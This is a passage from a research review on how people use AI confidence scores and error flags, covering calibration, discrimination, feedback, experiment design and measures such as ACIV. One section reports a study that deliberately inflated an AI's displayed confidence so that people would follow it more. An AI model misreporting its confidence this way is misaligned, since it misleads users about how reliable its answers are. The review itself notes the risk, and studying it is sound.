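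Small attainable gains are also hard to detect. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% takes about 200 answers in each group. Detecting a rise from 80% to 81% takes about 25,000, and usually more if each participant gives several answers. Researchers can estimate the attainable gain from a pilot, and should probably choose another task if the gain is tiny.

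A null result is more informative when people had a lot of room to improve. Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law-school admission test and help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no significant improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They based this on the upper bound, which exaggerates the room for improvement, but say that the grouped version supports the same conclusions.

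### Answering before or after the advice

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's. RAIR and RSR require this initial answer, but giving it may change how people use the advice. In the 2023 experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, radiologists and readers of heart traces were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrests, and found that answering first brought people closer to the ideal rate of following the AI but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. If a product will show its answer straight away, at least one group in the experiment should also see the answer straight away.

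Chance may also have changed some answers in the eardrum study, where participants saw the images again in a new order and diagnosed them from scratch. In 284 cases, about 9% of those where they and the AI had both been right, they gave up their correct answer. The advice is unlikely to explain this, so some of the other changes were probably due to chance too. A group that diagnosed the images twice without AI would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

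*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows people the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages to isolate what each adds. A researcher could also show an answer and its warning separately, but each stage gives people another chance to think, which could itself change their decisions.

### Feedback and first impressions

Feedback after each answer can turn a literal reader into an informed one, but only if the reader gets enough of it. Someone who judges 20 answers in the running example will see only three or four flags, too few to learn that 47% of flagged answers are wrong. Outside the laboratory, people may discover an error months later or never. An experiment with immediate feedback could therefore make a badly labelled signal look more useful than it would be in practice.

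The order of the cases matters too. In the heart-trace experiment, Cabitza and colleagues had the AI answer the first five cases correctly so that participants wouldn't start with a bad impression of it. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later, so five correct answers may have made participants trust the AI too much.

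### Invented AIs and extra errors

Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI. This lets researchers decide exactly when the AI is wrong, but their choices can affect the result. In the eardrum study, all the evidence on wrong advice comes from three images. Participants working alone were right only 41% of the time on those images, compared with 67% on the others, so the simulated AI mostly failed on images where people needed help.

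Researchers who want to see more errors can add some. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a mammography study shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the six radiologists. Changing answers this way wouldn't work for testing a real error detector, because its scores would still apply to the original answers. Choosing more cases that the AI actually got wrong avoids this problem but changes the value of the warnings. If 30% of answers in the running example were wrong and the detector were just as good, 77% of flagged answers would be wrong instead of 47%. But 8.7% of unflagged answers would also be wrong, so checking everything would be almost as good as using the flags. The value of the flags would drop from 630 units to 90.

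Researchers can reweight the results to match the real error rate, but this doesn't show how people would have behaved if they had seen fewer errors.

### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, often crowd workers, and experts may respond differently. Hedman and colleagues found that on the three images where the AI was wrong, doctors with at least 11 years' experience were right 36% of the time with its advice, compared with 17% for medical students. Yet the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 20 percentage points for the doctors and 18 for the students. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), American military cadets followed wrong advice less often than the general public (3.9% against 9.0%), but they had no similar advantage in accepting right advice.

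How participants are paid also affects how much they check. Those who earn a fixed fee per question have no financial reason to check anything, while those who earn a bonus for right answers, with no charge for checking, may check far more than they would at work. To reproduce the running example, a researcher could deduct one cent for each check and ten cents for each error the participant lets through. Even these deductions can't reproduce a doctor's fear of harming a patient. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer matters more to them, as with an email to their boss compared with judging the mood of a tweet.

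### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to replace the participants with a program. The simplest program follows a fixed rule, such as checking every answer whose displayed risk is above 10%. It can process a million cases in seconds, so it's useful for estimating the attainable gain, choosing a sample size and finding mistakes in the analysis. But it can't show whether people would follow the rule, and the result may depend entirely on whether the programmer made it take the displayed risk literally or correct for known errors in it.

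A researcher could instead fit the rule to data from real people, or ask a language model to play a participant. Fitted rules are more believable for small changes, such as moving a threshold, than for a new kind of warning that nobody in the data saw. Language models can react to new wording and layouts, but unlike people, they don't get bored and can look things up with little effort. They may also share the AI's mistakes, which would make them more likely than a person to accept its wrong answers.

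Before relying on simulated users, a researcher should test whether the simulation can predict the results of a human experiment that was not used to build it. The simulation needs to predict the difference between the warning and its controls, since it can match people's average accuracy and still get the warning's effect wrong.

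## Do people decide better when calibration or discrimination improves?

Better calibration can help people who take the stated probabilities at face value, but people who already know how those probabilities correspond to actual error rates gain only from better discrimination. To learn which group most people resemble, researchers need to vary calibration and discrimination separately. Few experiments do this cleanly, and some intended to test calibration mostly changed discrimination.

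### Moving all the confidence scores up or down

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their minds. The AI identified 70% of the photographs correctly, and people working alone identified 65%. The AI was equally accurate for all three groups of 42 participants, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual confidence scores stayed within 15 percentage points of the average.

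| Average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 27% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 27% | 41% | 7.2 points |

(The switching rates are low partly because participants had often chosen the AI's answer already.)

A reader who took the AI's scores literally would make roughly these mistakes. The overconfident AI's scores ran from 65% to 95%, so a literal reader who is right 65% of the time alone would almost always follow its advice and gain about 5 points. The underconfident AI's scores ran from 45% to 75%, so the same reader would reject a lot of good advice.

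The researchers called an AI calibrated if its average confidence matched its accuracy, a weaker requirement than being right 80% of the time when it shows 80% confidence. The comparison isolates calibration only if all three AIs ranked the photographs in the same order.

Few people noticed the distortion. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI seemed unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group.

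In a second study, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but the gains in accuracy hardly changed from the first study: 7.0 points with the underconfident AI, 12.5 with the calibrated one and 8.0 with the overconfident one. People warned about overconfidence switched to wrong advice less often than in the first study (32% instead of 41%), but they also switched to right advice less often (20% instead of 27%). They trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were just as accurate.

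One possible reason is that the warning gave the direction of the distortion but not its size. Its example, an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, had a gap twice as large as the real one. Subtracting 20 points from every score would have produced the range that the underconfident AI displayed, and the warned participants did behave much like the people who used that AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people told that their AI was underconfident should then have followed it much more often, and they didn't. Li and colleagues suggest that people treat misplaced confidence as a character flaw, as they would in a coworker, and become wary of everything the AI produces.

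### A correction that people barely responded to

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, recalibrated a neural network that predicted rain and another that predicted loan repayment. Expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Each participant saw 20 predictions from one version of a system, learned the outcome after each, and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Each version had 30 participants for rain and 35 for loans.

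Recalibration did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the system, or the correlation between its predictions and their ratings. In the photograph experiment, a distortion of similar size lowered accuracy by about 5 points. These results may not conflict, because correlation is a poor measure of the harm from miscalibration. If every forecast of rain rose by 10 points and people became correspondingly more willing to cancel picnics, they would cancel too many, but the correlation would stay the same.

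A different correction did strengthen the correlation. Nizri and colleagues took it from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

The researchers set *γ* to 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an earlier survey. With this value, people would treat a displayed 90% as 79% and a displayed 10% as 17%. For people to act on 79%, a system should therefore show 90%. In both tasks, ratings followed predictions more closely with this correction than with calibration alone.

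ECE would penalise these adjusted numbers, since outcomes shown at 90% would happen only 79% of the time. But the result shows closer agreement with the predictions, which doesn't always mean better decisions. The rain task couldn't show which decisions were better, because participants neither gained nor lost anything by cancelling.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Li and Steyvers tested discrimination more directly in 2025, in the experiment that accompanied their mathematical model. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They did this 100 times and saw the correct answer each time. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs.

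The table's last column gives the final accuracy that the formula from their model predicts for an ideal user who is equally accurate on every question.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC | Person's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

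Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, better discrimination raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. The inversion that the model predicts occurred with the AI in the bottom row, which made many more mistakes than the others but helped people as much as the best of them because its confidence was low when it was wrong.

Participants came within about 4 points of the formula in every group. With the useless signal, they could do slightly better than the formula, probably because they knew when they had seen the answer clearly in an animation. An ideal user would also use that knowledge, so the best possible performance is somewhat higher than the formula's.

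Discrimination had a good chance to help in this experiment. Participants got feedback on every answer, and looking at the AI's confidence took no effort. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so there was no particular reason for the AI's mistakes to fall on the animations people found hardest. Moving the scores of right and wrong answers apart can also change calibration, so a change in calibration may have contributed to the result, although 100 rounds of feedback gave participants plenty of opportunity to correct for it.

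### When "calibrated" means something else

The strongest evidence for calibration seems to come from *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with help from a simulated AI that was right about half of them. Each answer came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and miscalibrated advice by only 2.

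The researchers, however, defined calibration separately for each puzzle. They counted advice as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (8 puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (7 puzzles). The AI had medium confidence on the other 5.

A single answer can't be calibrated in the usual sense. In the running example, relabelled signal B shows 98% confidence beside 830 answers, 20 of which are wrong. The signal is well calibrated for those answers as a group, but Fregosi and colleagues' definition would count the 20 wrong ones as miscalibrated. Under that definition, an AI's advice would always be calibrated only if the AI never gave high confidence to a wrong answer or low confidence to a right one.

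The two sets of puzzles differed in discrimination. In the calibrated set, every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC was 1. In the miscalibrated set the order was reversed, so the AUROC was 0. Fregosi and colleagues equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity, which is another name for poor discrimination, and they cite Li and Steyvers, who distinguish calibration from metacognitive sensitivity.

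Even as a test of discrimination, the comparison is flawed because everybody saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together. They all used a single signal, whose high and low labels pointed the right way 8 times and the wrong way 7 times. Someone who followed every high-confidence answer and ignored every low-confidence one would do well on the 8 and badly on the 7 because of how the researchers had sorted them. The 18-point difference is therefore good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from a better-calibrated AI. The two sets also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

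The same confusion appears in an earlier experiment, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), in which people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had to rely on the AI's stated confidence. The researchers called an answer calibrated if its confidence corresponded to its correctness. In their calibrated condition, the AI was right 70% of the time. They drew its confidence uniformly from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones.

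Those numbers describe a signal with poor calibration but excellent discrimination. Every answer rated above 55% was right and every answer rated below 45% was wrong, which gives an ECE of about 0.27. The AUROC was 0.96. An ideal user could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. Participants who saw only such answers, and got feedback after each bet, judged 89% correctly, so they did very well despite the poor calibration.

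### Two earlier results that seem to disagree

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people an AI's confidence changed how they used the AI but did not make them more accurate. The 72 participants predicted whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 20 practice cases and then 40 more, with feedback throughout. Half of the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and these numbers were well calibrated.

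Participants who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%. Without this information, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Yet final accuracy did not differ significantly.

The reason seems to be that there was little to gain from knowing the AI's confidence. In the experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%. People were also less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, including the lowest, where both did poorly. Somebody with no other information about a case should therefore have followed the AI whatever its confidence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that confidence scores might improve decisions if people knew things that the AI didn't.

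Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that making the scores less accurate could help. They asked people to choose between two options when identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment or a person's income level. They presented the advice as an AI's, but it was the average of earlier participants' answers. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on individual questions.

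The researchers first collected thousands of responses and built a model of what people do with advice. People left their answer unchanged about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. The researchers then searched for a way of distorting the confidence that would lead the modelled people to the best final answers. If *A* is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended option, their formula displays

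1 / (1 + e^−(*αA* + *β*))

where *β* sets the lowest confidence that people ever see. If *β* is 1, for example, nobody sees a score below 73%. The best settings made the AI look more confident than it should have.

In a test with new British participants, 50 per task, final accuracy was higher with the exaggerated scores than with the original ones, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined these results with those from American participants.

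The formula never changes the order of the scores, so discrimination stayed the same and only calibration got worse. Exaggeration helped by making people follow the advice more often. Suppose that a person and an AI make independent mistakes on questions with two options. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 64%, roughly as with the paintings, the AI is right in 84% of their disagreements. Accepting the AI's answer in ten more disagreements would then add a net seven or so right answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 65%, as in the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI is right in only 56% of disagreements, and accepting its answer in ten more would add about one. Overconfidence is therefore more likely to help when the AI is much better than its users and they follow its advice too rarely.

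Exaggerating an AI's confidence can mislead people, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They say their method isn't currently suitable for practical use. An expert who sees the same inflated confidence as a novice may give up a better answer for the AI's. Fregosi and colleagues add that confident wrong advice is especially dangerous when the stakes are high and users can't notice the distortion. A developer could instead explain that the AI is usually more accurate than people, but Vodrahalli's participants already knew its overall accuracy and still ignored much of its advice.

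### Learning to correct a distorted scale

People who use a distorted signal for long enough may learn what its numbers mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who watched an animation of dots, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The AI was right half the time. The animation had equal numbers of dots of every colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the confidence score related to the feedback.

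The researchers drew the scores for right and wrong answers from two bell curves, as in their earlier model. They kept the distance between the curves the same in every group, so discrimination didn't change. Moving both curves up made the AI overconfident, and moving both down made it underconfident. For a fourth group, the researchers swapped the curves, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

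| Scale | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 40 trials, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. People with the reversed scale had much more trouble. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of the people in each of the other groups.

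Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which two numbers describe how a person reads the scale. If the AI shows confidence *c*, the person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*c*)

The first number, *b*, is the person's baseline trust. The second, *w*, is their sensitivity to the confidence score. Someone who takes the score at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a bad sign.

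After each trial, the person compares their belief with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both numbers then change in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α*′ × (*g* − *v*) × logit(*c*)

The learning rates *α* and *α*′ can differ from person to person, and between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

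The researchers estimated that people started with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69. When the AI shows 90% confidence, such a person believes it has an 89% chance of being right. In the overconfident group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for trust (*b*) and 0.05 for sensitivity (*w*), so if the AI is wrong, *b* drops to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next time the AI shows 90% confidence, the person believes it has an 82% chance of being right.

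By the end, baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to nearly 3. With these values, people would start to believe the AI at a confidence of about 66%. The best cut-off was about 75%, so they had made most of the correction.

The model also suggests why the reversed scale was so hard to learn. People begin with a positive *w*, so they have to pass through a stage where the score seems meaningless before they can learn the reversal. The non-learners had stopped there, with an average *w* of 0.01, while those who learned reached −2.15. Scores are sometimes reversed outside the laboratory too, as DeepSeek-R1's highest confidence scores were in the test described earlier.

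Most signals would be harder to learn than these. The scores of right and wrong answers hardly overlapped (the AUROC was above 0.99), so participants only had to find the cut-off between them. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which gave participants many errors to learn from. Participants also had no opinion of their own about the answer to distract them.

Feedback can also mislead people. Dhuliawala and colleagues inserted five confidently wrong answers after the tenth question in their betting game, then returned to the original pattern. People who saw these answers bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who didn't see them. Five answers that were right despite low confidence reduced trust less. With nine confidently wrong answers, people judged 72% correctly up to the fortieth question, but 84% in the last twenty.

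### Does feedback explain the disagreement?

If people can learn to correct a distorted scale, calibration should matter most when they get no feedback. The table compares the experiments on this point.

| Experiment | What changed | Feedback during the main task | Accuracy of AI / people alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average confidence | No | 70% / 65% | Distortion cut the gain by about 5 points |
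| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Exaggerated confidence | No | 78–90% / 64–73% | Distortion raised accuracy |
| Nizri and colleagues | Calibration error | Yes | About 80% / not measured | Little change in how ratings followed predictions |
| Li and Steyvers, 2026 | Shifted scale | Yes | 50% / no independent answer | Distortion hurt at first, then people corrected it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Confidence shown or hidden | Yes | 75% / 65% | No significant change in accuracy |
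| Li and Steyvers, 2025 | AUROC | Yes | 66% / about 55% | Accuracy rose by 11 points |

The first four rows fit the idea. Shifting the scale changed decisions when people had no feedback and made little lasting difference when they did. But feedback can't explain why overconfidence hurt in one experiment and helped in another, since neither experiment gave any during the main task. The AI's advantage over its users is a better explanation. Feedback also can't explain the last two rows, where people had it throughout but only one experiment found an improvement. The difference there is that people in the census task had no better answer to switch to.

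The second photograph study also gave people feedback on ten practice answers, but their results didn't improve. Ten answers are far too few to reveal the 10-point distortion that participants were supposed to detect, because the accuracy observed over ten answers from a 70%-accurate AI is typically off by about 14 points. People would need well over 100 answers to tell reliably that an AI reporting 80% confidence was right only 70% of the time. Participants in *Learning to Trust* needed far fewer because their AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly. Good discrimination may therefore make poor calibration easier to correct.

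*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about feedback, although its AI displayed no confidence scores. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the early conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people hadn't learned to tell the two apart.

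Even with feedback, people didn't learn fully. In the first of the experiments, with 123 participants, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on a fifth question where they had been unsure of their own answer. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback tended to increase reliance on an AI adviser over time, though reliance fell after a bad experience.

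Outside the laboratory, feedback can be one-sided as well as late. In the running example, someone who checks only the flagged answers will gradually learn that about half of them are wrong, but won't learn about the 20 errors among the unflagged answers unless those errors cause noticeable problems later. They could therefore learn to correct the label on the flagged answers and still be mistaken about the rest.

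None of these experiments varied calibration, discrimination and feedback independently in a single task. Researchers could do this by giving everyone the same AI answers but changing the confidence scores. Some groups would see every score raised by a fixed amount. Others would see some scores shuffled between right and wrong answers, then relabeled to stay calibrated. Half of each group would see the correct answers as they went. If feedback lets people adjust for inflated scores, raising the scores should lastingly worsen decisions only in the half that never sees the correct answers, while shuffling should worsen them in both halves.

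## What if the signal repeats what the person already knows?

So far, the reader in the running example has caught no errors without help. Real readers often notice a wrong date or an impossible dose by themselves, and a flag on an error they have already fixed does not help them.

Suppose the reader spots and repairs 70 of the 100 errors while reading, at no extra cost, and misses the other 30, which cost 300 units in total. A developer can add one of two signals. Signal 1 flags 80 errors, including all 70 that the reader already spots. Signal 2 flags only 60, but these include all 30 that the reader misses. Each signal also flags 90 of the 900 right answers. The reader checks every flagged answer that they haven't already repaired.

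| | AUROC | Checks | Errors still missed | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | 0 | 30 | 300 | – |
| Signal 1 | 0.85 | 100 | 20 | 300 | 0 |
| Signal 2 | 0.75 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 180 |

Signal 1 discriminates better but has no net benefit, because its 100 extra checks fix only 10 errors. For a reader who never spots an error unaided, the ranking reverses, with Signal 1 worth 630 units and Signal 2 worth 450.

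An evaluator who knows which errors people catch can exclude those errors. Among the 930 answers that this reader would accept, Signal 1 flags 10 of the 30 errors and has an AUROC of 0.62, while Signal 2 flags all 30 and has an AUROC of 0.95.

Ordinary relabelling doesn't solve the problem. Of the answers that Signal 1 flags, 47% are wrong, so a calibrated label would read "47% risk". But of the flagged answers that the reader hasn't repaired, only 10% are wrong. If each check cost 2 units, a reader who believed the label would spend 200 units on checks to prevent 100 units of loss.

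This example also assumes that the reader keeps reading as carefully as before. If they checked only the flagged answers, the total cost would be 370 units with Signal 1 and 550 with Signal 2. Both are worse than having no signal, but Signal 1 would now be better than Signal 2 because it replaces work the reader has stopped doing.

### Measuring what a signal adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define a measure for this, the agent-complementary information value (ACIV). If *D* is a person's own decisions and *V* is a signal,

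ACIV(*V*; *D*) = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

where *R* is the best average payoff anyone could achieve with that information. In the example, the ACIV is 0 for Signal 1 and 180 units for Signal 2. The measure uses people's decisions as evidence of what they know, on the grounds that any information they use will eventually affect what they decide. A plain "accept" can hide a lot of doubt, though, so it's better to record people's confidence as well.

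To estimate ACIV, a researcher trains one model to predict the truth from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. The researcher then works out the best action under each model and compares the payoffs. The estimate depends on the kind of model used. When Guo and colleagues estimated the value of one set of chest X-ray information in three ways, they got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108.

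The study also compared five image-recognition models with radiologists' written reports on X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the truth. Every model added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports, and the reports added something to every model. One model was the most informative at every action threshold tested, so a hospital could choose it without first agreeing on how serious each kind of mistake is.

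In data from an earlier experiment on deepfake videos with 5,524 participants, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, which shows that people can leave much of this value unused.

To test whether ACIV predicts which AI will help people more, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs were about equally accurate, but the first AI's ACIV was still nearly twice as high. The table shows how much each AI reduced people's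 average error, in percentage points.

| Explanation shown with the prediction | AI with higher ACIV | AI with lower ACIV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| How much each fact affected the prediction | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| The same, with highlights where the AI added information | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The AI with the higher ACIV helped more only when the interface highlighted the facts that let the AI add information people lacked. Across all three kinds of explanation, the difference between the AIs was 0.28 points and not statistically significant.

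This may be because ACIV compares the AI with the best possible use of people's first estimates, which would include correcting any consistent mistakes. Real people don't correct these, so even an AI with nothing new to add can help somebody who always guesses too low. ACIV therefore measures how much new information a signal contains, not how much the signal will improve people's decisions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

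A redundant signal can also do harm. Suppose a reader doubts any answer that doesn't cite a source, and this habit works as well as the detector in the running example. They doubt 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so 47% of the answers they doubt are wrong. A new detector then flags the same answers for the same reason. The chance that a flagged answer is wrong is still 47%, but the reader may think that two independent checks have found a problem.

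The odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 9. The reader's doubt is eight times as common for wrong answers as for right ones, so it raises the odds to 8 to 9, a 47% chance. If the reader multiplies by eight again for a flag that only repeats this doubt, they get 64 to 9, an 88% chance, and might throw out an answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect: treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Amin and colleagues model it for a person and an AI who both estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but ignores the overlap, and their expected squared error is

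1 / *T* + 2*λτ*ₐ / *T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ

Each *τ* is a precision (one divided by a variance). *τ*₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *τ*ₕ that of the person's clues and *τ*ₐ that of the AI's clues. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ are both 1, so the person's expected squared error without the AI is 0.50. Suppose also that *τ*ₐ is 0.5, so the AI is half as well informed as the person.

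| Overlap | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.52 |

With 75% overlap, the AI still helps an ideal user a little, but someone who ignores the overlap would do better without the AI. Amin and colleagues prove that a weak enough AI always harms such a person if the overlap is above 50%. At 75% overlap in this example, the AI stops doing harm only when it is as well informed as the person.

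They didn't test the model on people, although they cite experiments in which people neglect correlations. They suggest training AIs to predict what people miss. A developer of an error detector could do this by giving more weight in training to errors that human reviewers missed.

A signal can be worth much more to someone who has their own information than it would be alone, if the two sources of evidence are independent. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy patients. If only one result is available and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both are positive and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%.

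### When higher confidence should mean less trust

To combine their own judgement with an AI's, people need to know how the two are related. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that calibration can't replace this knowledge. Even if two forecasters are calibrated, every fixed rule that really combines their forecasts will sometimes do worse than the worse forecaster.

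In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) examine what this means for a rational decision-maker, which they define as someone who never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence or their own increases. Confidence here means confidence in an outcome, such as a fracture, rather than confidence that the AI's answer is right.

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI examine 1,000 X-rays for new fractures. The table shows how many X-rays fall into each group and what share of that group actually shows a new fracture.

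| | AI shows 30% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is low | 400 X-rays, 10% fractured | 200 X-rays, 80% fractured |
| Doctor's confidence is high | 200 X-rays, 70% fractured | 200 X-rays, 40% fractured |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 600 X-rays it gives a 30% chance of showing a new fracture, 180 do, and of the 400 it gives a 60% chance, 240 do. The doctor's confidence is informative too. But when both are confident that an X-ray shows a new fracture, it often shows an old, healed one that both have mistaken for new.

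The best rule is to diagnose a new fracture when exactly one of them is confident, which gives 780 correct diagnoses. A rational doctor can't follow this rule, because a doctor who diagnoses a fracture when only one of them is confident must also do so when both are, and can then get at most 740 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and every rational rule falls short of the best one. This can happen even if the AI's confidence is the true probability given everything the AI can see, because the person may have seen something the AI can't. They don't show that such situations are common.

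The obstacle disappears if the AI's confidence is human-aligned, meaning that an outcome is never less likely when both the AI and the person are more confident in it. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

maximum alignment error = max of [P(outcome | *h*, *a*) − P(outcome | *h*′, *a*′)]

Here *h* and *a* are the person's and the AI's confidence in one group of cases, and *h*′ and *a*′ are their confidence in another group where neither is lower. In the X-ray example, the alignment error is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If every right decision is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, there is always a rational rule whose accuracy is within 2.5 times the alignment error of the best rule's accuracy. An alignment error of 0.02 therefore lowers an ideal rational user's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and an error of 0 doesn't lower it at all.

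A developer can achieve human-alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, a doctor with low confidence would see 10% instead of 30%, and 80% instead of 60%. A doctor with high confidence would see 70% instead of 30%, and 40% instead of 60%. A doctor who diagnosed a fracture whenever the number shown was above 50% would then get all 780 right.

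These new numbers already take the doctor's opinion into account. A doctor who saw 40% and raised it because of their own confidence would be counting their judgement twice. The theorem guarantees that a good rational rule exists, but someone still has to tell doctors what the number includes.

### Evidence from four tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for alignment errors in existing data from 471 Americans. The participants judged paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes before and after seeing an AI's confidence. They became more confident in an outcome when the AI was more confident, regardless of their initial judgment, which fits the assumption that they are rational. They outperformed the AI only on the cities task, where the AI was almost perfectly aligned with them.

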